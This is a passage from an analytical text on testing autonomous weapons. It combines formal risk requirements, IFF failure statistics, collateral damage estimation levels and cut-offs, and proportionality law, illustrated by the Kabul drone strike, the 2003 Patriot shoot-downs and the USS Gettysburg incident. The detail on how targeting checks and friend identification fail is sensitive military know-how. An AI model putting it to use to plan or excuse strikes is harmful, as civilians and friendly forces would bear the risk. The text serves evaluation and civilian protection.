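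Testers of an autonomous weapon should use the recorded data, because the weapon could have consulted all of it. Software that read the radar directly would have avoided the altitude error, unless one of its components passed a faulty summary to another. The software would still have had to decide whether an aircraft that flew towards the ship and answered no warnings was a threat. Testers could replay the encounter with a fighter in place of the airliner and see which differences in the data, if any, change the weapon's decision.

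### The Kabul drone strike

In August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US forces expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August they followed one by drone for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for a US aid organisation. Analysts saw him stop at a building they associated with Islamic State. They also saw men load containers into the car and thought the containers held explosives, but they probably held water. A missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children, at his home.

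A tester would have labelled Ahmadi "civilian" and his cargo "water". If he had been carrying a bomb to the airport, he would have been taking a direct part in hostilities and the attack could have been lawful. His status therefore depended on the contents of his containers, which the drone's camera could not show.

The strength of eight hours of observation as evidence depends on how well it distinguishes a bomber from an aid worker. Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts had given a 5% chance that this car carried a bomb, and that the stops and the loading were 90% likely for a bomber and 30% likely for an aid worker. Those observations would raise the chance to only about 14%, which is 0.05 × 0.9 divided by the sum of 0.05 × 0.9 and 0.95 × 0.3. Watching him make more ordinary deliveries would add little. A tester who has to supply such figures must ask how many innocent drivers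 would have looked the same.

Lieutenant General Sami Said of the US Air Force, who conducted the official review, found no violation of law. He blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. Testers who accepted that finding would record an outcome failure but not a decision failure, although critics of the strike considered the checks inadequate.

Said also found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the strike, though a viewer could easily miss the child. The standard US estimate of civilian harm would not necessarily have included that child because, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the method leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. Testers therefore need a separate requirement that the weapon keep checking for people near the target until it can no longer steer away.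 They can test this by adding a child to the simulated scene two minutes before impact, then one minute, then ten seconds.

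## Attacks on one's own side when identification is uncertain

A person's status as a civilian can change with what he does, but a friendly aircraft stays friendly for the whole run. The scenario's author gives it a side, the simulator stores that side, and no reviewer will dispute it. A ban on hitting friends is therefore easy to write:

□(impact on i → ¬friendly(i))

Armed forces find it hard to avoid attacking their own side. Friendly fire caused 24% of US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress. A weapon in the field has to use its own sensors and radios to infer which side an aircraft is on.

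### Identification friend or foe

In identification friend or foe (IFF), a ship, ground battery or aircraft sends a radio query, and a transponder on a friendly platform automatically returns a coded reply. IFF has several modes, which can work together or alone, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, all coalition aircraft used Mode 1, which is unencrypted. Mode 4 was the encrypted mode at the time, and US forces have since introduced Mode 5.

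A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, because an enemy should not have the key. Silence is weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft may also fail to reply if its transponder has lost power, jamming drowns out the signal, or someone has not loaded the current codes. Civilian airliners do not answer the encrypted military modes. Even when a reply arrives, the weapon's software may attach it to the wrong track (its running record of an object).

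Many forces have a second way to recognise friends. Aircraft on Link 16, a military data network, automatically send messages giving their position and identity, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* on the naval history blog Station HYPO. These messages help only while the network is working.

### The chance that a silent track is friendly

Suppose a weapon detects 1,000 tracks, of which 300 are friendly and 700 are enemies that never reply. The chance that a silent track is friendly is the number of silent friends divided by the number of all silent tracks:

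| Friends whose replies arrive | Silent friends | Silent enemies | Chance that a silent track is friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 700 | 2.1% |
| 88% | 36 | 700 | 4.9% |
| 60% | 120 | 700 | 14.6% |
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |

In the last row silence carries no information, so the chance is the same 30% as before the query.

Suppose a commander lets the weapon fire at a silent track only if the chance that it is friendly is at most 5%. Jamming cuts the reply rate of friendly units to 60%, but the weapon's software still uses 95%. It calculates a risk of 2.1% and fires, although the real risk is 14.6%, nearly three times the limit.

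### An outcome requirement, a risk limit and a warning requirement

Lee and colleagues accept that in many applications nobody can eliminate failures, because the environment is too unpredictable. A weapon that relied on IFF alone and had to satisfy the outcome requirement in every possible run could never fire at a silent track, so it would let all 700 enemies through. If the weapon fires at silent tracks, a search will sooner or later find a run in which one of them is a friend. Testers cannot judge from that counterexample whether the weapon takes more risk than its commander would accept.

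They also need a risk limit:

□(attack on i → p(i) ≤ 0.05)

Here p(i) is the probability that i is friendly, given the information the weapon had or could reasonably have obtained. The margin, 0.05 − p(i), changes gradually, so it can guide a search. As jamming cuts the reply rate from 95% to 90% and then to 60%, the margin falls from 0.029 to 0.009 and then to −0.096.

The 5% limit reflects a judgment about how to weigh friendly losses against missed enemies. At exactly that limit, firing carries a 5% chance of destroying a friend, and holding fire carries a 95% chance of letting an enemy through. A commander who is indifferent between the two treats one friendly loss as equal to 19 missed enemies. That may be reasonable against slow drones, but a captain whose ship could be sunk by a single missile might accept a higher risk of hitting a friend.

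A limit on each attack doesn't cap the total number of friendly aircraft attacked. If 95% of replies arrive, a weapon that fires at every silent track in the table stays within the limit each time and still attacks 15 friendly aircraft. Testers can estimate the total by adding up p(i) for all attacks in a run, and a commander can set a separate limit on that sum.

As with the evidence score for civilians, testers cannot take the reply rate used to calculate p(i) from the weapon's software, and have to determine what rate the weapon could have measured. Suppose the weapon queries ten aircraft that it has identified as friendly from their Link 16 messages, and four do not reply. If the true reply rate were 95%, four or more of the ten would fail to reply only about once in 1,000 attempts, so there is good reason for the software to stop using that figure.

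A warning requirement tests whether it does:

□(□[0,60] (r < 0.88) → ◇[60,90] warning)

The simulator calculates r, the true share of friendly aircraft whose replies reach the weapon. If r stays below 88% for a minute, the weapon must be reporting a degraded link at some point in the next thirty seconds. The 88% threshold comes from the table, which shows that at much lower rates a missing reply alone no longer satisfies the 5% limit. A weapon can fail this requirement in a run without any attack, so testers can find the defect before it leads to a shooting.

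If jamming starts five seconds before a weapon attacks its own side, the weapon may have had no chance to detect it. In that case, the attack breaks the outcome requirement but satisfies the other two, and testers should record an accident that the commander's limit allowed for. If the jamming has lasted ten minutes, the same attack would probably break all three requirements.

### How likely each fault is

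The results of adaptive stress testing depend on the probabilities that testers give to the faults. Three kinds matter most here:

| Fault | What the simulator changes | What testers must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder failure | One aircraft stops replying | How many aircraft fly with a dead transponder, and how many crews notice |
| Stale track data | The weapon receives an old position or identity | How old the data can be |
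| Lost data link | Position messages from all aircraft stop at once | How often outages occur and how long they last |

An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second is five kilometres from its plotted position if the data are 20 seconds old, far enough for an identification reply to be assigned to another aircraft's track.

Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one time step to the next, given the state of the simulator. That suits gusts of wind, but not a dead transponder, which fails to answer every query. Suppose a weapon queries an aircraft twelve times in a minute and each query has a 5% chance of going unanswered. If testers treat the queries as independent, the probability that all twelve go unanswered is 0.05¹², with a natural logarithm of about −36. If 4% of aircraft fly with a dead transponder, that probability is about 0.04, with a natural logarithm of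 about −3.

This difference can change which failure the search reports. Suppose another failure depends on a pilot flying a strange approach and has a log probability of −20. Under the assumption of independence, the search ranks the strange approach as more likely and may never report the dead transponder, which is actually far more probable.

The weapon's software can contain the same mistake. If it treats two silences as independent, the second lowers its estimated probability that the track is friendly from 2.1% to 0.1%. If most silences come from dead transponders, the second adds almost no evidence and the estimate should stay close to 2%.

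Faults in different systems can also have a common cause. Suppose IFF is down 5% of the time, Link 16 is down 10% of the time, and the track data are stale 5% of the time. If these faults were independent, all three would occur together in one run in 4,000. But if a jammer or a power failure causes all three 2% of the time, they occur together in at least one run in 50, or 80 times as often. Testers who assumed independence would rank the runs in which the weapon has the least information near the bottom of the list.

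Testers can correct this within the method, because the probability of a disturbance may depend on the simulator's state. They add to that state the condition of each transponder and any cause that several faults share, such as a jammer. For quantities such as delays, they can use a joint distribution. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, drew waypoints and winds from a normal distribution with a covariance matrix, which can represent quantities that vary together.

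Testers can also make transponder failures too likely, and then every search may end with the same kind of attack, on a friendly unit whose transponder did not respond. To avoid this, they can run separate searches that each start with a given fault already present, so that the likelihood ranks failures only by what else had to go wrong.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

On 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew queried the track, received no reply and fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several causes:

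- The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have. The Tornado met them as it began its descent.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit did not show. The board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the whole mission.
- The battery could query in Mode 4 but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.
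- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery.

The crew had about a minute to decide and followed their rules of engagement. US investigators also found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Testers could simulate this by delaying the shot by 10, 20 or 30 seconds.

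In the second shoot-down, on 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White in his US Navy F/A-18C. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but that the published summary did not explain the misidentification.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed both cases and found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and operators had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also eroded the skills crews needed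 to keep track of aircraft.

Conditions in Iraq were very different from a heavy missile attack. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio the task force put at 4,000 to one. At that ratio, if 95% of friendly aircraft reply to identification queries, 200 friendly flights stay silent for every enemy missile, so a silent track has a 99.5% chance of being friendly. To reduce that chance to 5%, the track's flight path would have to be 3,800 times as likely for a missile as for a friendly aircraft. This result is rough because the ratio compares flights with missiles rather than tracks with tracks, but criteria broad enough to match a routine descent could hardly have provided evidence that strong.

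Both shoot-downs broke the outcome requirement. The Tornado crew obeyed their orders, but the orders did not account for how many friendly aircraft were in the air, so that shoot-down would very probably have broken a 5% risk limit too. Neither official account gives a probability. The published findings on White's aircraft don't show what evidence the batteries had, so testers cannot judge whether that shoot-down broke the limit.

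The warning requirement was also not met in the Tornado case, although the battery alone could not have met it. A battery querying an aircraft for the first time cannot tell a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder from an enemy one, and the Tornado's cockpit did not warn its crew of the failure. The head of RAF Strike Command afterwards recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off and that the cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. Too little has been published about White's aircraft to say whether a failed link contributed.

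The limits also make it more likely that a real attacker gets through. The task force judged that Patriot had destroyed eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth. If testers measure only attacks on their own side, a battery that never fires will get the best score, so they need to measure missed attackers as well.

### The Red Sea, December 2024

Late on 21 December 2024 (Zulu time), the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first destroyed its target after both crew had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching drones and missiles at the ships for hours, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles.

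In December 2025, the Navy published its investigation into USS Gettysburg's shootdown of a Navy F/A-18. The cruiser's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly, sometimes showing old replies and sometimes not displaying Mode 5, and those on watch did not know it was not working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Shukla's (2026) *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an Indian Air Force officer's analysis of the investigation, reports that the ship's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day in the week before the shootdown, and that the crew did not report five IFF failures in the last five hours.

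Link 16 had also been down for about three hours that evening. It came back more than two hours before the shooting, but investigators still listed a problem with its position messages. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown", according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The cruiser had to reduce its radar coverage for a helicopter landing until shortly before the shots, and the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar. A model that treated these problems as independent would have given their combination a probability close to zero.

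The attack broke all three requirements. The outcome requirement as written would count only the first missile, because the second never hit. Testers who want to count both shots should replace "impact" with "attack".

There is a strong case that the captain's decision broke the risk limit, though investigators gave no probability. They found the decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. The lead jet had slowed to 300 knots and checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. As with the Vincennes, a tester would count these facts if the ship could have learned them in time.

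The warning requirement had failed hours or days earlier. A screen that keeps showing old replies is especially dangerous because it looks much like a working one. The search can reproduce this fault by freezing the IFF display while the simulated aircraft keep moving.

In its short summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy blamed a lack of joint training, weak backup among the crew and poor cohesion across the strike group, and did not mention IFF. But a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other types of warship and that the Navy had worked to fix the software. If several ships run the same faulty software, testers should not model a second ship's IFF as an independent check on the first.

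### Kuwait, March 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E jets while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely, according to US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

The command did not say which weapon was responsible and declined to comment while the investigation continued. Unnamed sources suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The shoot-downs broke the outcome requirement three times. To judge whether they also broke the risk limit or the warning requirement, testers would need to know what replies the shooter received and whether its IFF was working.

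## Collateral damage estimation as a pass-or-fail standard

A weapon can correctly identify an enemy rocket launcher, destroy it inside the permitted area and still kill a family in the house next door. US forces estimate such harm before a strike with a standard procedure called collateral damage estimation (CDE), which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe in the same 2015 instruction that covers no-strike lists. The result is "low" or "high", so a tester might want to use CDE as a ready-made pass-or-fail test.

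### Five questions and five levels

Staff must answer five questions before any attack. In simplified form they are:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected objects or hazards such as chemical stores within reach of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
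5. Is the harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

To find out who is at risk, analysts work through up to five levels of analysis. At each of the first four, they look up a radius in a table and draw a zone of that width around the target, called the collateral hazard area. If no civilian building or other protected object lies inside it, the result is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise the result is "high" and they go on to the next level, which uses more specific data and places more conditions on the attack.

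| Level | What the analysts use | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One radius that covers nearly all non-nuclear weapons | Under 10% probability of a serious wound |
| 2 | A radius for guided weapons in general | Under 10% probability of a serious wound |
| 3 | A radius for the particular weapon | Under 10% probability of a serious wound |
| 4 | A radius that also depends on the type of building nearby | Under 1% structural damage |
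| 5 | An estimate of casualties | A cut-off number in the rules of engagement |

Some targets go to level 5 whatever the distances, including any that also serve civilians.

Each radius combines the reach of the weapon's effects with its usual error, and the compilers round it up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in the 2009 version of the instruction that the radius used to be called the "effective miss distance". In a search, the radius works like the stand-off distance around a protected site, so the margin is the distance from the target to the nearest house minus the radius.

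Suppose the house is 200 metres away and the radii for levels 1 to 4 are 600, 350, 250 and 120 metres. The margins are −400, −150, −50 and 80 metres, so the result is "low" at level 4. This holds only if the weapon meets the conditions for level 4. Otherwise the level 3 radius applies, and the house is 50 metres inside it.

Testers have to evaluate a strike on a moving target using its distance from civilian buildings at detonation. Suppose a lorry is 250 metres from the nearest house when a weapon with a radius of 120 metres is launched, and the lorry drives towards the house at 15 metres per second. If the weapon detonates ten seconds later, the lorry is 100 metres from the house, and a strike that was "low" at launch has become "high".

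### What the thresholds allow

A strike with a "low" result can still hurt people. At levels 1 to 3, the result means that a person outside the hazard area has less than a 10% chance of a wound that needs treatment in a medical facility. The calculation assumes someone standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. The Joint Chiefs warn that weapon effects can reach significantly further on flat, open terrain.

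Like the limits on mines, this threshold applies to a rate, so a search cannot check it on one trace. Suppose testers simulate 100 strikes, each with a person standing at the edge of the radius, and 14 of those people are seriously wounded. Even if the true rate were exactly 10%, about one in eight such sets of 100 strikes would seriously wound 14 or more people. Testers would need a much larger sample to show that the radius is too small.

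The Joint Chiefs word the level 4 threshold in two ways. In one place it is less than 1% "fractional structural damage", which limits how much of a building is damaged. In another it is less than a 1% probability of such damage, which limits how often damage occurs. A strike certain to damage 0.5% of a building would meet the first wording but could fail the second.

Injury to people remains the main concern at level 4. The Joint Chiefs assume that civilians are indoors, where collapsing walls and flying debris cause most of the injuries. They say that blast debris has been a significant hazard in operations, although nobody has yet characterised its effects.

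### A casualty estimate at level 5

At level 5, analysts calculate the following for each building or outdoor area affected:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × casualty factor

The casualty factor is the fraction of the people present who are likely to become casualties. It is either 1.0 or 0.25, depending largely on whether they are indoors and how close they are to the explosion. Analysts add up the results and round the total up to a whole number.

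Suppose 10,000 square feet of an office building lie in the hazard area. The population table gives 4 people per 1,000 square feet by day and 0.8 by night, so the estimated number of people in that area is 40 by day and 8 by night. At a casualty factor of 0.25, the estimates are 10 casualties by day and 2 by night. If the rules of engagement set a cut-off of 5, the result is "low" with the restriction "night attack only".

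Small changes in the inputs can change this result:

| Change | Day | Night | Result with a cut-off of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | Low, at night only |
| 24 people sleep in the building instead of 8 | 10 | 6 | High |
| The casualty factor is 1.0 | 40 | 8 | High |

Moving the aim point by a metre can cause the last change. An indoor area gets the factor 1.0 if any part of it lies in the inner half of the hazard area, so the night estimate jumps from 2 to 8 when one corner of the building enters that half. The margin, 5 minus the estimate, falls from 3 to −3 with no values in between to guide a search. The estimate also jumps at twilight, which analysts use as the boundary between the day and night figures when they lack better information, although office workers don't all leave at that moment.

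The estimate is also an average. If each of the eight people had an independent one-in-four chance of being hurt, more than five would be hurt in only about 4 strikes in 1,000. If instead one strike in four collapsed the building and injured everyone inside, the average would still be 2, but a quarter of the strikes would exceed the cut-off.

### Correct procedure and actual harm

CDE appeals to testers because it produces numbers and a program can apply it to thousands of runs. The Joint Chiefs call it simple and repeatable, but analysts can reach different estimates from the same facts because they may base the calculation on either the nearest building or the weakest one. Outside testers also lack the data. The radius tables are on a password-protected military network, and the population table in the released instruction is a blank form for each command to fill in.

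Testers who have the data could write:

□(attack on i → low(i) ∨ approved(i))

The testers calculate low(i) themselves from the data the weapon had, and approved(i) is true if someone with the necessary authority has approved the attack despite a "high" result. This requirement tests whether the weapon applied the procedure correctly, which is a different matter from whether the strike caused excessive harm. Three runs with a cut-off of 5 show the difference:

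- The weapon attacks at night with a correct estimate of 2. Thirty people have taken shelter in the offices, and 20 of them are hurt. The weapon followed the procedure.
- The weapon attacks at noon using the night figure. It is a public holiday and the building is empty, so nobody is hurt. The weapon broke the procedure.
- The weapon destroys one empty army lorry at an expected cost of four civilian casualties. The result is "low", but many lawyers would consider the harm excessive.

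The last run passes because the calculation contains no term for military advantage. Whether the harm would be excessive is one of the five questions, but comparing the estimate with the cut-off doesn't answer it. A "high" result doesn't forbid the strike either. The Joint Chiefs define the cut-off as the number above which a regional command must refer the target to the defence secretary or the president, unless they have delegated the decision. A weapon that is out of contact cannot refer a target, so the cut-off would have to become a ban on any strike above it.

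The Joint Chiefs warn that neither analysts nor commanders should think the figures "in any way constitute ground truth", and that other factors may outweigh the estimate in a commander's decision. Staff must tell the commander about the added risk if the images used for an estimate are more than 90 days old.

The procedure also leaves out several causes of civilian harm:

| Exclusion | Effect on a weapon test |
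|---|---|
| Malfunctions and unknown delivery errors | A guidance fault that sends the weapon into a school doesn't change the estimate |
| People whose presence nobody can predict | A child walking past adds nothing to the estimate |
| Secondary explosions | A hidden ammunition store next door adds nothing to it either |
| Many direct-fire weapons, including tank guns, machine guns and aircraft guns of up to 105 mm | The weapon needs no estimate |

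The Joint Chiefs exempt direct-fire weapons from collateral damage estimation (CDE) because the danger comes from where the rounds land, not from the blast of a warhead. Commanders must still consider distinction and proportionality. But if testers required only that a weapon follow CDE, a robot with a machine gun would pass every run because CDE doesn't apply to it. The exemption also covers 40 mm and 105 mm guns of the kind that US gunships carry, including the gunship that fired on the hospital in Kunduz.

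A more basic gap is that the estimate begins after someone has identified the target. According to the Joint Chiefs, feedback from operations indicates that misidentification causes most collateral damage incidents. A weapon could therefore calculate every estimate correctly and still misidentify its target.

Testers can use the exclusions to direct a search. Among runs that satisfy the procedure, the algorithm looks for the one in which simulated casualties most exceed the estimate. Testers have to limit how unlikely the scenario may be, as they do with errors in a no-strike list.

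A strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 is an example of what such a search might find. A US bomb aimed at two snipers in a building killed more than 100 civilians, and the military found that the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State. Defense Daily, a trade publication, reported that staff made no estimate just before the strike, because the snipers threatened Iraqi troops within 65 metres and earlier observation suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. Even a full estimate would have left out the explosives. The investigating officer, Brigadier General Matthew Isler, concluded that the commander would have refused the strike if he had known how many people were there. John Emery, who has written on the ethics of such estimates, called the strike negligent and the harm foreseeable.

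### The casualty cut-off value

In an interview with Defense Daily, Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer, traced the cut-off value to the first night of the war in Afghanistan. On 7 October 2001, the crew of an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him were not civilians. Gersten, who headed the Predator cell, believed they were bodyguards. A few months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so that such arguments would not delay a commander.

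In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the casualty limit was 30, according to Defense Daily. During much of the Obama administration, the limit was zero for most targets, until the rules were relaxed at the end of 2016. Higher-value targets could have a higher limit. Estimates are rounded up, so with a limit of zero, even 0.1 expected casualties would make a level 5 result "high".

The cut-off did not necessarily stop a strike. When Gersten was a senior officer in the campaign against Islamic State, he sometimes asked General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for authority to go up to 15. He recalls that Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to use his own judgment. This is one officer's recollection, but it suggests that a tester who treated the number as a prohibition would misread how commanders used it.

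The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had not found it "effective or useful". The classified successor to the 2015 instruction omits it.

Critics of the cut-off made several arguments:

- David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, said that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires. By prolonging the war, it gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.
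- Gersten thought a fixed number could not allow for the confusion and speed of combat, which commanders train to handle.
- Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official who advises the Dutch organisation PAX, objected that the number meant little if nobody knew whether the estimates were accurate.

Supporters saw the casualty cut-off mainly as a check on commanders. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that without a number or something like it, nothing forces a discussion of how many civilian casualties are acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, a British organisation that investigates civilian harm, argued that officers far from the battlefield need such a check. He also argued that lower cut-offs led to fewer civilian casualties, but Defense Daily gives no figures for this, and lower cut-offs may have come with other restrictions that also reduced harm.

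The case against a fixed number is weaker for an autonomous weapon. Gersten wanted to leave the decision to a trained commander at the moment of the strike, but an autonomous weapon may strike when no commander is available to decide. Someone then has to set the limit before launch, and without a number, a level 5 estimate cannot be scored as a pass or a fail.

Garlasco's objection applies equally to people and machines, because a precise limit is of little use if the estimate is wrong.

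### The French procedure

*Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French armed forces' doctrine centre (CICDE), describes a similar method. It calls the method a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework, and the US instruction likewise treats the estimate as an aid to the commander. But the French document warns that an authority who fails to follow the method, even unintentionally, could face severe military or criminal penalties.

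The French limit applies to the probability that a person will be injured or killed. The defence staff sets it, and the CICDE gives 0.1%, 1% and 10% as examples. A limit on probability and a limit on numbers can give opposite verdicts:

| Strike | Expected deaths | Limit of 1% per person | Cut-off of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people each have a 0.9% chance of dying | 9 | Pass | Fail |
| One person is certain to die | 1 | Fail | Pass |

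As with the risk limit on silent tracks, a limit per person doesn't cap the total, so testers could use both limits together.

The two countries can also count the same people differently. Suppose ten people stand around a bunker in a simulated run. The French method leaves out voluntary human shields who are taking a direct part in hostilities, but counts civilians who gather there without obstructing the fighting. The US method counts human shields whose status is unknown. The scenario's author would have to specify why the people came and what information the weapon could have about their reasons.

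### How estimates compare with actual casualties

The US military has tested its weapons extensively, but little public evidence shows whether its casualty estimates are accurate. A 2010 study for the Joint Staff called for checking the estimation process against real-world data. A 2018 follow-up, quoted in Defense Daily, found that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data". The process might overestimate casualties in some situations, preventing lawful strikes, and underestimate them in others. Larry Lewis, who worked on both studies, said that strikes on buildings systematically caused civilian casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving the strikes.

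The Pentagon told Defense Daily in 2021 that its estimation process was rigorous and routinely updated with analysis of weapons and strikes. It considered isolating one software tool's effect on civilian casualties impractical because many other factors matter. Lewis disagreed and said he and others had observed differences between predicted and actual harm. Neither side gave a numerical comparison, and none appears to have been published.

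Garlasco said that targeting staff used old census figures for Iraq in 2003, and that the military stopped ground investigations in 2015. Without these investigations, nobody can reliably compare predicted deaths with actual deaths. Simulation alone can't fill this gap. If testers populate the simulated houses from the same table that the estimate uses, the simulation and the estimate will agree even if the table is wrong.

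The Pentagon later began to build an organisation that might have collected the missing data. In 2022 it launched a plan to reduce civilian harm, then issued a department-wide instruction, *DoDI 3000.17* (2023). By October 2024 it had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 posts, according to the Stimson Center (2024).

The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. If so, testers would need to check who can now approve a strike before they define approved(i).

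Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. Truthout's summary of that investigation, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025. Service members now use AI systems, including Palantir's Maven, to assess the civilian environment around targets. If such a system supplies the population figures for an estimate, testers must check it too.

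Counts of the dead are also uncertain. The Pentagon reported that three air strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Its staff relied on intelligence, imagery and public reports, without visiting the sites or interviewing anyone. Airwars counted at least 258 possible deaths from the whole Yemen campaign. The Pentagon was still assessing 15 other incidents. Zahn writes in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (*Lawfare*, 2026) that the military has not accounted for dozens of victims. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, also used the report to update its figures for operations in 2018 and 2023.

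Suppose planners had expected 200 deaths from the Yemen campaign. Their estimate would have been 47 too high by the Pentagon's count so far and at least 58 too low by the Airwars count.

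## Proportionality and the reasonable commander

Additional Protocol I forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher bar for convicting a person, because the harm must be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" advantage.

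Neither text defines "excessive". In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out a test when it convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. Judges ask whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers often call this person the reasonable commander. One incident in the case was the shelling of a football match with a crowd of about 200. The judges accepted that the crowd included a significant number of soldiers, but held that anyone firing on such a crowd, with many children in it, would clearly expect excessive harm.

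The reasonable commander test settles whose point of view judges should take, but it does not quantify "excessive", so a programmer cannot get a threshold from it.

### The missing coefficient

A tester might try to write the rule as:

□(attack on i → H(i) ≤ k × A(i))

Here H(i) is the expected civilian harm from attacking target i, A(i) is the anticipated military advantage, and k is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a political scientist at the Hebrew University, calls k a coefficient and says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that nobody can say what it should be. The Israeli think tank INSS (2023) also finds no general formula for proportionality and says people usually balance the considerations case by case.

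The argument that no formula can capture the rule has five premises:

1. Lives and military advantage share no unit.
2. The advantage of an attack depends on the wider operation.
3. The judgment may use only what the attacker could know beforehand.
4. Experts disagree about how much harm is excessive.
5. The law assesses the attacker's reasoning as well as the result.

### Lives and advantage

Military advantage consists of ground gained and enemy forces weakened, neither of which can be measured in lives. Commanders can rarely estimate how many people an attack will save. Zając (2023), in *AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality*, points out that even the harms have no common scale. Most people could not say whether making twenty families homeless is worse than killing one person, and they would distrust anyone who claimed that it was acceptable to make seven families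 homeless to save a life, but not eight.

However, people often compare things that have no common unit. Zając expects reasonable people to agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy one tank is nearly always excessive and that killing one civilian to do so usually is not.

Sometimes a commander must weigh lives against lives. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argued in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) that a state should trade its soldiers' lives against those of enemy civilians at roughly one to one. Zając applies this rate to a US captain who had two wounded men and was under fire from a house. The captain fired missiles at the house, knowing that a mother and child were inside. If the wounded men would otherwise have died, Hurka's rate would allow the attack, but it would forbid the same attack on a house with two mothers and four children. Zając adds that commanders seldom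 face a choice this clear.

A tester who counts lives must also decide whether they all count the same. Provost and Wijenayake argue in *Collateral kids* that the law requires attackers to give harm to a child more weight than harm to an adult. Zając rejects any ranking of civilian lives because it could lead people to treat some civilians as acceptable targets. A tester who simply adds up casualties gives them equal weight and so adopts Zając's position, perhaps without realizing it.

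### The wider operation

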